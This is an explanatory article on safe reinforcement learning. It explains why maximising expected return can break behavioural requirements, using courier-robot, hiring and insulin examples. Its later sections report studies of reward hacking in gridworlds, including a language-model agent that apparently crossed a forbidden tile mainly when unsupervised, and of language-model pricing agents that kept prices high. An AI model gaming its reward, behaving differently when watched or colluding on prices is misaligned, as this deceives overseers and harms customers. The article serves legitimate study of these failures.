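# Performance and safety in reinforcement learning: why maximising expected return does not secure acceptable behaviour

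## Expected return and behavioural requirements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that later scores tend to be higher. Nobody tells the system the right action, whereas in supervised learning a program studies examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists games, robotics, the cooling of data centres, finance, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models among the uses of reinforcement learning.

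The algorithm optimises only the score, but people usually care about other things too. A delivery robot can be very quick and still run into pedestrians more often than its owner or the pedestrians will accept. Describing this situation exactly requires a few terms from the field and a distinction between two kinds of demand on a system's behaviour.

### The standard objective

Suppose a company trains a courier robot to carry parcels across a town. The robot's situation at each moment, which technical papers call a state, includes its position, its battery charge and whatever its sensors detect ahead. The robot takes an action, such as turning into a side street, and then receives a reward, a single number that in this example depends only on how promptly the parcel arrives. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always take the main road" is a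 policy, and so is "toss a coin at the depot". One complete trip is an episode, and the full record of its situations, actions and rewards is a history, which many papers call a trajectory.

The return is the sum of the rewards in a history. The action that brings the highest immediate reward may not lead to the highest return. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage to a dense cluster of users while its battery runs low. Staying put brings the highest immediate reward, but leaving to recharge may bring a higher return, because a drone with an empty battery fails its mission.

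The same policy does not produce the same history every time, since traffic, weather and other people vary. What the standard objective measures is therefore an average: the return of each possible history, weighted by the probability of that history under the policy. This is the expected return. For a policy π it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and the symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over histories that π produces. An optimal policy is one for which no other policy has a higher J. The factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, allows a designer to count later rewards for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, works through an example: with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives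 after 17, so the quicker policy comes out ahead. Where an episode has a known end γ can simply be 1, and the courier's trips need no discounting.

The courier has two routes. The fast route has an expected return of 10 and a 0.02 chance of a collision on each trip. The slow route has an expected return of 8 and a 0.001 chance of a collision. The company will accept an average of at most 0.005 collisions per trip.

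### Ranking policies and dividing them

Performance is how well a policy does on the stated objective, which here means its expected return. A behavioural requirement is a condition, such as the company's limit on collisions, that the policy's behaviour must meet regardless of its performance.

Applied to the two routes, and to a policy that tosses a fair coin between them, the two ideas give different kinds of answer:

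| Policy | Expected return | Rank by return | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Within the limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 1 | 20 | No |
| Coin toss | 9 | 2 | 10.5 | No |
| Always slow | 8 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

Expected return ranks the policies, whereas the collision limit only divides them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Wachi and colleagues write such a requirement in general form as a function f of the policy, and call a policy feasible, meaning acceptable, if f(π) ≤ 0. For the courier, f is the average number of collisions per trip minus 0.005, which is 0.015 for the fast route and −0.004 for the slow one, so only the slow route is acceptable. Only the sign of f matters, so making the slow route safer would not make it more acceptable. No amount of extra return would make the fast route acceptable either, because f depends only on collisions.

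A limit on either return or collision rate divides policies into those that meet it and those that don't. One could also rank policies by collision rate, or make return a requirement by setting a minimum of 8.5. None of the three policies would then meet both that minimum and the limit on collision rate, so a set of requirements can rule out every available policy.

Designers set a limit of five collisions per thousand trips in advance so that the acceptable number does not depend on how much time the robot could save by colliding more often. The exact cutoff is artificial. A robot with 5.1 collisions per thousand trips is hardly worse than one with 4.9, so the limit should not be mistaken for a fact about the moral weight of collisions, and a robot that meets it is not necessarily beyond reproach.

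A more basic doubt is whether a requirement is separate from the goal at all. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, formulated the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. Murphy comments that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". The distinction between ranking policies and dividing them holds whether or not the hypothesis is true, because the two operations give different results for the same three policies.

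### Forms a requirement can take

The company's rule limits expected cost, where cost is a signal, separate from reward, that measures unwanted behaviour. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and its expected total cost per trip must be at most 0.005. Wachi and colleagues count this among the most popular forms of requirement, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return. It is also the usual form in a constrained Markov decision process, where the goal is to find the highest expected return among policies whose expected costs stay within set limits.

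Policies with the same average number of collisions per trip can differ in how many trips involve a collision. Suppose one policy has a single collision on five trips in every thousand, and another has five collisions on one trip in every thousand, with none on the rest in either case. Both average five collisions per thousand trips. If the company is concerned about any trip with a collision, the first policy is five times worse.

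A limit on the probability of a bad episode captures that difference. The designer defines a bad episode, for instance one with any collision or one whose total cost passes a threshold, and caps how often such episodes may occur. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. Limiting average consumption would be inadequate here, because a car whose average just fits the battery could still strand its driver on about half of its journeys.

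A bad episode contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a bad episode can never exceed the average number of unsafe steps per episode. A policy that keeps the average at or below 0.005 therefore keeps the probability at or below 0.005. The reverse does not hold. If the limit is 0.002, the policy with five collisions on one trip meets it for the probability of a bad trip, which is 0.001, but exceeds it for the average, which is 0.005. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, proves that a suitable limit on cumulative cost guarantees the limit on probability exactly when the discount factor γ is 1. When γ is below 1, unsafe steps late in an episode count for less in the total, and the probability can exceed its limit by a margin that shrinks as γ approaches 1.

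Some requirements apply at every step. A warehouse robot must never exceed walking pace near a person, even if it behaves well for the rest of the day. The limit can vary, as in Wachi and colleagues' example of a car on a road where the speed limit changes. These requirements are harder to meet than they look because a state that satisfies them now can still lead to an unavoidable violation. For example, a robot may be at the prescribed distance from a wall but moving too fast to stop in time. A check of the current state shows only whether it satisfies every condition now. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) accordingly distinguishes states that pass this check from states from which the policy will continue to satisfy the conditions.

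Conditions that apply to every step must often hold with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues observe that such strict conditions usually increase safety and lower return, and that the choice depends on the application. For the courier, a ban on all collisions would rule out both routes, since even the slow one leads to a collision about once in a thousand trips.

Finally, a requirement can be relative, meaning that the new policy must be no worse than the baseline policy (the one already in use). *AI Safety*, a web page by machine-learning researchers at the University of Massachusetts, gives the example of a calculator in an insulin pump that decides how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes receives before a meal. Too much can push blood sugar dangerously low. A medical researcher who wants to improve the calculator may have no acceptable number of such episodes in mind, but can reasonably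 insist that they become no more frequent than under the present settings.

A relative requirement is only as strict as its baseline. If the courier already uses the slow route, a new policy with three collisions per thousand trips fails, although it is well within the company's absolute limit. If the courier already uses the fast route, a policy with nineteen collisions per thousand trips passes.

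### Three questions that people run together

Asking whether a trained system will behave well can mean asking whether its designer wrote the right reward, whether its policy meets the requirement, or whether the available data are enough to tell. The answers can differ for the same system.

A delivery robot that is rewarded whenever a parcel lands on a doorstep could learn to leave parcels on the nearest doorstep instead of the correct one. It would be useless for deliveries even if it hit nobody and so met its collision limit. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a policy scores well on the reward as written but does not do what the designer intended. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still exploit a faulty reward.

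The fast route is the opposite case. The reward measures what the company wants, prompt delivery, but the policy that delivers most promptly breaks the collision limit. One could also describe this as a fault in the reward, because the designer left collisions out, and the literature sometimes does so. Murphy retells Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that is rewarded for making paper clips and turns the whole world into a factory. He classifies it as misspecified reward, yet the mistake he attributes to the user is forgetting to specify constraints, such as not killing people. Both descriptions fit the story, but they suggest different repairs, and a designer who checks only that the reward measures the task well will not find the problem with the fast route.

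Whether a policy meets its requirement is a fact about the policy and the world in which it operates, and it depends on when the requirement applies. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety only after learning has finished from those that also aim for it during training. The difference matters a great deal for a robot that learns on real streets, because it may collide with things while it is still learning to avoid them.

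People have to estimate the true collision rate from a limited number of trips, and the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the company tries each route 100 times, and that collisions on different trips are independent. The fast route, whose true collision rate is four times the limit, will get through all 100 trips without a collision about 13 per cent of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). The slow route, which is acceptable, will have at least one collision about 10 per cent of the time, and a single collision in 100 trips would suggest a rate twice the limit.

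The number of trips needed to check a policy grows quickly as the harm becomes rarer. A policy exactly at the limit of 0.005 has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 600 trips without harm, so it takes roughly 600 clean trips to show a record that a worse policy would be unlikely to produce. For a limit ten times stricter, it takes about 6,000. If the requirement is relative to a baseline, the baseline's rate is uncertain too. When a company trains a policy purely from records of the old one, nobody has yet run the new policy.

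*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) treats the amount of data needed to find a safe policy as a separate problem from how to search for one. Evidence is also the main concern of Seldonian algorithms, which let the user cap the probability that the algorithm returns a policy with unacceptable behaviour.

### What "safety" covers

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call the term "safe reinforcement learning" heavily overloaded. They find four meanings in use: consistent performance across varied conditions, staying within constraints, having an objective that matches the true one, and accepting human intervention. Gu and colleagues collect further definitions. Under one, an agent is safe if it never enters a state that people have labelled unsafe. Under another, it is safe if it can always return to the states it has visited, so that its errors are reversible.

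From here on, "safety" means any behavioural requirement that nobody may trade away for a higher return. This covers more than physical harm. Gu and colleagues mention racially discriminatory recommendations alongside robots that injure people. The UMass researchers report a case with no physical danger, in which they applied three standard algorithms to data on 43,303 students to predict university grades from entrance exam scores. The average errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, to the disadvantage of women. The researchers then required a difference of at most 0.05. This was a prediction task, with no sequence of actions, but the requirement has the same structure as the courier's, with a measure of behaviour and a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

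Much of the technical literature uses "safe" more narrowly, often to mean only that expected cost stays within a limit. In that sense, a courier could count as safe if it averaged no more than five collisions per thousand trips, which is not what a pedestrian would take the word to mean.

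## How the highest-scoring policy comes to break a requirement

Suppose the company trains its courier robot with an algorithm that seeks only the highest expected return. The algorithm chooses the fast route, which has an expected return of 10, over the slow route, which has 8, and the robot breaks the company's collision limit.

The algorithm does not end up mixing the two routes. If the robot takes the fast route on a share p of its trips, its expected return is 8 + 2p and its average number of collisions per trip is 0.001 + 0.019p. Both rise with p. Because the algorithm maximises only the return, it ends at p = 1, where the collision rate is also highest.

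The algorithm has correctly maximised expected return here. A weaker algorithm that never found the fast route would have met the collision limit by accident, and improving it enough to find that route would have made the robot more dangerous.

The same reasoning applies to any set of policies. Let Π be all the policies available to the algorithm, and let A be the acceptable ones, for which f(π) ≤ 0. The algorithm looks for

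$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi)$$

which means a policy in Π with the highest expected return. The function f does not appear in this expression. The best policy overall is therefore sure to be acceptable only if some acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one. (If the two kinds tie for first place, the algorithm may return either.) Whether the condition holds depends on the environment and on what the reward measures, and nothing in the objective makes it hold.

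A trained system can end up outside the acceptable set in four main ways. The reward may omit the requirement, the requirement may conflict with the objective, the reward may count the harm but let gains outweigh it, or limited data may lead the algorithm to a policy that is worse than it appears. These four overlap, and several can affect the same system.

### The reward omits the requirement

The courier's reward leaves out collisions, so a trip with a collision scores as well as an equally prompt trip without one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) give a milder example of a missing attribute in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. If a self-driving car's reward counts progress towards the destination but not passenger comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly.

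Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that optimising a reward can severely damage things the reward leaves out. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once. The person gives a robot an objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

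The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an attribute missing from the objective were still above its minimum in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This would increase the objective, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no value can fall below zero and the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two,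 for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total value rises at first and then falls as optimisation continues, so early results can look encouraging.

The proof depends on competition for resources. If meeting a requirement does not reduce the reward, optimisation may not lead the policy to break it. A reward for speed, for example, creates no pressure to change a robot's paint colour, because colour does not affect speed. In the courier's town, avoiding collisions does reduce the reward, because the safer route is slower.

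### The requirement conflicts with the objective

A policy can break a requirement even when the objective measures exactly what it should, so finding out what the reward left out does not always solve the problem. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this by fitting a straight line to data in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, the *Science* paper that presented the Seldonian formulation.

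An employer wants to predict job applicants' aptitude using only a score for the quality of their résumés. Half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Aptitude, Y, follows a bell curve with mean 1 in group A and mean −1 in group B, with variance 1 within each group. The résumé score, X, equals aptitude plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The employer chooses the predictor that minimises mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between predicted and actual aptitude.

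The best straight line follows from a few averages. Both X and Y average 0 across all applicants, so the line passes through the origin. The variance of Y is 2, of which 1 comes from differences within the groups and 1 from the difference between them. Noise adds another 1, so the variance of X is 3. Because the noise is unrelated to aptitude, the covariance of X and Y is simply the variance of Y. The slope that minimises squared error is therefore

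$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{2x}{3}$$

A third of the variation in résumé scores is noise, so the most accurate line moves every score a third of the way towards the overall average of 0.

This pull shifts predictions for the two groups in opposite directions. Applicants in group A have an average résumé score of 1 and an average aptitude of 1, but their average prediction is 2/3, so the line under-predicts them by 1/3. Applicants in group B have an average score of −1 and an average prediction of −2/3, so the line over-predicts them by 1/3. The gap between the groups' average errors is therefore 2/3, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. If an employer had limited that gap to 0.1, the most accurate line would far exceed the limit.

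A straight line can have no gap between the two groups' average errors. For a line of slope a through the origin, the average errors are a − 1 in group A and 1 − a in group B, which are equal only when a = 1. That line, ŷ = x, has a mean squared error of 1, while the most accurate line has a different slope and a mean squared error of 2/3.

Thomas and colleagues rule out the explanations for the gap that a data analyst would probably try first. The groups are equally large, and the training data and the future applicants come from the same distribution, so neither group sizes nor biased records are the cause. A small sample does not explain the gap either. They fitted lines to 10,000 simulated sets of 1,000 applicants and found an average gap of 0.67, and an infinite amount of data would produce the line ŷ = 2x/3 and the same gap.

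They also rule out the choice of a straight line, because they take 2x/3 to be the most accurate of all possible predictors. This is wrong, because their derivation treats the combined distribution of the two groups as a single bell curve, which it is not. The most accurate predictor is a slightly bent curve, ŷ = x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2), where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. It lowers the mean squared error only from 0.667 to about 0.662 and still leaves a gap of about 0.65, so correcting the mistake does not help the employer.

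Hiding group membership does not help, because the predictor is never given it. Revealing it could help, since with plenty of data, a separate line for each group would bring the average error in both groups close to zero. But résumés often do not state the group, and separate lines can still leave a gap when samples are small. In another simulated population, lines fitted to five people from each group produced an average gap of 0.42. The remaining cause is the objective, because the predictor that minimises squared error does not equalise the groups' average errors.

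This example is from supervised learning, but the point also applies to reinforcement learning. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) observe in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of the work, that both kinds of learning search a set of possible solutions for the one that maximises an objective. Regression searches for the most accurate predictor, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The argument about the acceptable set relies only on this shared form, though the size of the gap is specific to this example.

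Thomas and colleagues also found a conflict between expected return and a safety requirement in reinforcement learning, using a simulation of insulin dosing for one person with type 1 diabetes. The reward penalised low blood sugar more heavily than high blood sugar. The researchers then required that time spent with high blood sugar not increase. Each of the 27 candidate policies either broke this requirement or had a lower expected return than the baseline policy. A standard algorithm that pursued only return increased the time with high blood sugar even with a year of data.

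When the highest-scoring policy breaks a requirement, it may be right to change either the policy or the requirement. Somewhat more high blood sugar may be acceptable if it means fewer dangerous lows, and a doctor might well drop the limit on high blood sugar on learning that meeting it would cause more of them. But an algorithm that maximises return makes this trade-off before anyone has considered it.

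### Gains outweigh a harm that the reward counts

Subtracting a penalty for each of the courier's collisions changes the algorithm's choice of route only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the company sets the penalty at 50. The fast route now scores 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 9 and the slow route 8 − 0.001 × 50 = 7.95, so the algorithm still picks the fast route. To reverse the order, the company would need to know how large a penalty to set.

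Knox and colleagues examined ten published reward functions for self-driving cars in detail and were able to apply a simple test to nine. They compared the score of a car that stays safely parked with that of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

Another way to test a reward is to calculate how often a car may crash before driving scores lower than staying parked. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, along with smaller terms for such things as speed and progress. Suppose, for illustration, that only the three larger amounts count and that a parked car scores 0. A car that arrived on 40 per cent of its trips and hit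 a pedestrian or cyclist on the other 60 per cent would average 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, and so would rank above the parked car.

Knox and colleagues converted their nine rewards into kilometres driven per collision and compared them with human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Real-world standards hardly apply to one of the nine, which came from work on a racing video game, but they do apply to the other eight.

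These figures describe what the rewards would favour, but a trained car may behave better. Arriving safely scores higher than crashing or staying parked, so a car that can drive safely without losing time will do so. The weights matter when caution causes delay. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait. But if the reward deducts 0.1 for each second of delay and 10 for a collision, driving into the obstacle scores better than any wait longer than 100 seconds. The review found that most driving rewards add their terms together, which does not settle conflicts between safety and progress.

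Small crash penalties can help a policy learn early in training. An untrained policy crashes often, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, the algorithm may correctly find that staying still is the safest option for that policy, and then never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. Either way, a penalty weight that suits early training is the wrong one for judging the finished policy.

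Changing the terms of a reward can greatly reduce a harm without bringing it within a particular limit. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars to cross junctions without traffic lights. When they added a term for getting dangerously close to other vehicles and obstacles, collisions fell from 35.5 to 19.6 per cent of test runs in the lightest traffic and from 62.7 to 38.8 per cent in the densest. However, the share of runs in which the car left the road rose from 0.2 to 7.3 per cent in the lightest traffic and from zero to 12.8 per cent in the densest. Some of these failures surely reflect imperfect learning, so the reward weights don't explain them all. Even so, a designer with limits on both kinds of failure would have had to check each separately.

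### Limited data make a bad policy look good

So far we have assumed that each policy's expected return is known. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate it from data, and the estimate can be wrong even when the reward is right.

Suppose the company raises the collision penalty to 200. The fast route is now worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the slow route 8 − 0.2 = 7.8, so the acceptable route also has the highest true score. Suppose also that the company already knows how promptly each route delivers, and tries each one 100 times to estimate its collision rate. The fast route has about a 13 per cent chance of completing its 100 trips without a collision. If it does, its estimated score is 10, and the algorithm picks it because the slow route's estimate cannot exceed 8. A larger penalty does not help in these cases, because it is multiplied by zero observed collisions.

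In the insulin simulation, Thomas and colleagues tested a standard algorithm that estimated the return of each candidate policy from past data and chose the one with the highest estimate. The reward already penalised low blood sugar, but with small amounts of data the algorithm sometimes chose a policy that had a lower expected return than the baseline and caused more low blood sugar. Choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates makes such errors more likely, because an estimate may be the highest by chance.

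More data corrects this failure, because the fast route has only about a five in a million chance of completing 600 trips without a collision. More data would not have closed the gap in the hiring example or made the slow route score higher under the company's original reward. A designer who finds unacceptable behaviour therefore needs to know whether the algorithm misestimated the policy's performance or estimated it correctly by a measure that ignores the requirement. Collecting more data is a sensible response only in the first case.

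### How this differs from reward hacking

The formal definitions of reward hacking cover only some of these failures, though people often use the term for all of them. The definitions distinguish a proxy reward, which the algorithm maximises, from the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines reward hacking as poor performance on the true reward that results from optimising an imperfect proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes "poor" more exact by comparing the policy trained on the proxy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The trained policy is hacking the reward if its true return is lower than the base policy's.

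The fast route is not reward hacking under these definitions. The courier's reward measures prompt delivery, as the company intends, so the proxy and the true reward are the same, and the fast route scores highest. Likewise, the line in the hiring example minimises squared error without exploiting any flaw in how the employer measures accuracy. In both cases, the behaviour is unacceptable by a separate standard.

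If the true reward also covers collisions, the fast route might count as reward hacking after all, depending on how much a collision costs the company. If the slow route is the base policy and a collision costs 200, the fast route's true return is 6 and the slow route's is 7.8, so the definition in *Correlated Proxies* can apply. If a collision costs 50, the returns are 9 and 7.95, and the fast route is an improvement. The fast route breaks the collision limit in both cases, so even someone who prefers to speak of one true reward needs a separate way to check whether a policy meets the limit.

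The line between a flawed proxy and an omitted requirement is not always sharp. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their incomplete objective a proxy, and an omitted requirement can reasonably be described either way. The label matters mainly because of the repair it suggests. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that this condition is extremely demanding. If every policy is available, including those that choose at random, it can hold only if one of the two rewards is constant. That is a good reason to distrust proxies, but even a perfect proxy for prompt delivery would send the courier down the fast route, because the requirement would still be missing from the objective.

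### When the highest-scoring policy is acceptable

The requirement and the objective often agree, so maximising return can also produce acceptable behaviour. Suppose the town opens a cycle path on which the courier has an expected return of 11 and a collision chance of 0.002. The algorithm will choose the path because it is quick, and the company gets a safe robot even though it did not ask for one. In the insulin simulation, the reward penalised low blood sugar, which supported the requirement that low blood sugar must not become more common. Once the standard algorithm had about 75 days of data, it met that requirement in roughly 95 per cent of trials.

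Such agreement can end without warning. If roadworks finish and the expected return of the fast route rises to 12, an algorithm that is still learning will go back to that route. The reward has not changed and the robot's score has risen, so a company that watches only the score will think the robot is doing better.

The highest-scoring policy is acceptable if no available policy breaks the requirement. The company could delete the fast route from the robot's map, or fit a device that keeps the robot too slow to hurt anyone. If the designer knows which policies are dangerous, removing them is simple and reliable, and the algorithm can then maximise return without further restriction.

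It is hard to know which policies to remove. The courier has two routes with known collision rates, but a robot controlled by a neural network has a vast number of possible policies, and nobody can tell from the network's internal numbers which of them would injure someone. Even an expert's restrictions may be too loose. In the insulin simulation, Thomas and colleagues restricted the algorithm to a range of settings such as a doctor might specify. The range included near-optimal settings but also some that caused frequent low blood sugar.

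## Examples from pricing, fairness and AI agents

Researchers have found systems that score well while breaking a requirement in toy worlds, simulated markets, university records and office software. In some cases, a learning algorithm adjusted the system's policy to raise the score. In many recent studies, however, researchers only told an already trained language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to reach a target.

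If a violation appears only after training on a score, the score is the likely cause. The cause is less clear when a finished model breaks a rule. The model may be pursuing its target, but the violation may also come from earlier training, a misinterpretation of the task or a lack of skill.

### Toy worlds with a hidden score

Researchers built the simplest examples deliberately. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues designed grid worlds of at most ten cells by ten, in which an agent can only move up, down, left or right. The agent loses 1 point for every step, and in several of the worlds it earns 50 for reaching a goal. The researchers also calculated a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured what they wanted it to do. They trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In four worlds, both algorithms collected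 a high reward but did badly on the hidden score.

| World | What earned reward | What the hidden score counted | What the trained agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | Reaching the goal, with 30 points off for crossing a forbidden tile while a supervisor was present | The same, but with 30 points off for every crossing | Took the short cut across the tile when the supervisor was absent |
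| Boat race | Entering arrow tiles in the clockwise direction, for 3 points each time | Progress around the track | Moved back and forth over one tile |
| Box in the way | Reaching the goal | The same, with 5 or 10 points off for leaving the box stuck against a wall or in a corner | Disregarded whether the box got stuck |
| Tomato watering | Plants that looked watered | Plants that really were watered | Put on a bucket that made every plant look watered |

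In the boat race, an agent that goes back and forth over an arrow tile earns 3 points and loses 2 for the two moves, a gain of 1 point every two steps. Sailing proper laps earns the same total, so the agent gets no extra reward for behaving as the designers intended.

In a fifth world, the agent had information about the requirement. A robot had to reach a goal on an island without ever touching the water, even while it was still learning, and at every step it could observe its distance from the nearest water. Under each algorithm, the robot learned to reach the goal but stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither algorithm had any mechanism for treating the observed distance as a limit.

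Leike and colleagues expected both algorithms to fail on the hidden score, since neither can pursue a score it cannot observe. They also created each mismatch deliberately, so the experiments do not show how often real rewards contain one. The hidden score also differs slightly from a behavioural requirement. It counts progress as well as safety, so an agent that stands still and harms nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

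Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the worlds to text and ran language models in them. They first tested already trained models, giving them the grid in text symbols and a list of possible moves but no description of the aim, the reward or the rules. In the absent-supervisor world, GPT-5-mini averaged a reward of 28.09 and a hidden score of 13.39.

The model took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was present, which can explain the difference between the reward and the hidden score without any cheating behind the supervisor's back. The supervisor is present in about half of the episodes. A policy that always crosses the tile therefore loses 30 points on the reward in about half of the episodes and on the hidden score in all of them, an average difference of about 15. The measured difference was 14.7. Nobody had told the model that the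 tile was forbidden, so this result is weak evidence that it was exploiting anything.

Training produced stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on the reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the reward and the hidden score, and the gap between the two was smaller than it was afterwards. After training in the boat race, the two largest models averaged about 22 on the reward and close to 0 on the hidden score, because they had learned to shuttle over one tile. A different model, which sailed proper laps without any training on the task, earned only slightly more reward, about 24, but had a hidden score of 48.

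In the absent-supervisor world, the largest trained model reached about 40 on the reward and 25 on the hidden score. A policy that always crosses the tile could reach at most 35 on the reward, because it loses 30 points in half of the episodes. The trained model must therefore have mostly avoided the tile under supervision and crossed it otherwise, like the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. Çağatan and Zhao stopped this run before learning had settled because of its cost, so a longer run might have given somewhat different figures.

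The researchers argue that the models settled on the short cut because they hadn't explored enough to try the safe path first. That can't be the whole explanation, because the short cut earns more when the supervisor is absent, so a model that had tried both paths would still have reason to go back to it. When the researchers prompted a model to explore more, it took longer to settle on the short cut but still did so.

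### Sellers that keep prices high

In a market, a high return for sellers can be the problem. Suppose two competing shops each earn 10 a day at the competitive price and 12 if both charge more. A shop that undercuts the higher price earns 15 that day. But if its rival then drops to the competitive price for good, the shop earns 10 a day instead of 12, and after two such days it has lost more than the 3 it gained by undercutting. A seller that cares about long-run profit may therefore keep its price high, at customers' expense, without any agreement with its rival.

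Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. Each seller's reward was its own profit, and the sellers could not communicate. When one seller cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Training on profit clearly caused the high prices, but the programs needed a great many rounds to learn them, and the simulated market was much simpler than most real ones.

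Language models can reach high prices without being trained in the market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of markets in which different models compete, summarises earlier experiments with language-model sellers. The sellers quickly raised prices above the competitive level, although they did not communicate and nobody had mentioned coordination to them. How far prices rose depended on seemingly harmless details of the prompt, the written instruction each model receives. The sellers' written plans suggested they were trying to avoid price wars.

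*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated one of these experiments with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1. One of two prompts again led to significantly higher prices and profits than the other, though the results were further from monopoly levels than in the original. The paper then tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive benchmark, the price at which neither seller could gain by changing only its own price. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that benchmark. Adding a third seller that set prices at random had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for three sellers.

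*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a very different result for warnings. Pairs of similar, patient language-model sellers also sustained high prices, but a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to about $1.03 to $1.05. These prices were close to the cost of supplying the product and below the competitive benchmark, so the sellers gave up profit they could have made under ordinary competition. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement mechanism did. The differences may come from the models or from the wording. Either way, a regulator could hardly rely on a warning that might have no effect or might push prices below the competitive level.

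It is less clear that any of these sellers broke the law, because competition law mostly covers agreements between sellers, and these programs made none. The requirement they broke is easier to state as a limit on price, and a company could check that limit without deciding whether two programs had "agreed" to anything.

### Grades, loans and the choice of a fairness measure

The grade predictions mentioned earlier came from methods trained on real records, with accuracy as the score. Thomas and colleagues used linear regression, a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict grades for the first three semesters at universities in Brazil. On average, all three methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.3 points between the average errors for the two groups.

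With linear regression, the average errors for men and women have opposite signs partly because of how the method works. In its usual form, it makes the average error across all the training students exactly zero, so if predictions for men are too high on average, those for women must be too low. This does not limit the size of the gap between the two averages.

A gap of this size was avoidable with the same data. Two versions of a Seldonian regression algorithm kept it within 0.05 with a probability of about 95 per cent, and they always returned a predictor. The standard methods did not search for such a predictor because their objectives did not include limiting the gap.

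A university might prefer to require the same average prediction for men and women, rather than limit the gap in their average errors. A group's average prediction is its average real grade plus its average error, so if the two groups' average real grades differ, no algorithm can make both their average predictions and their average errors exactly equal. Someone then has to choose between the two requirements.

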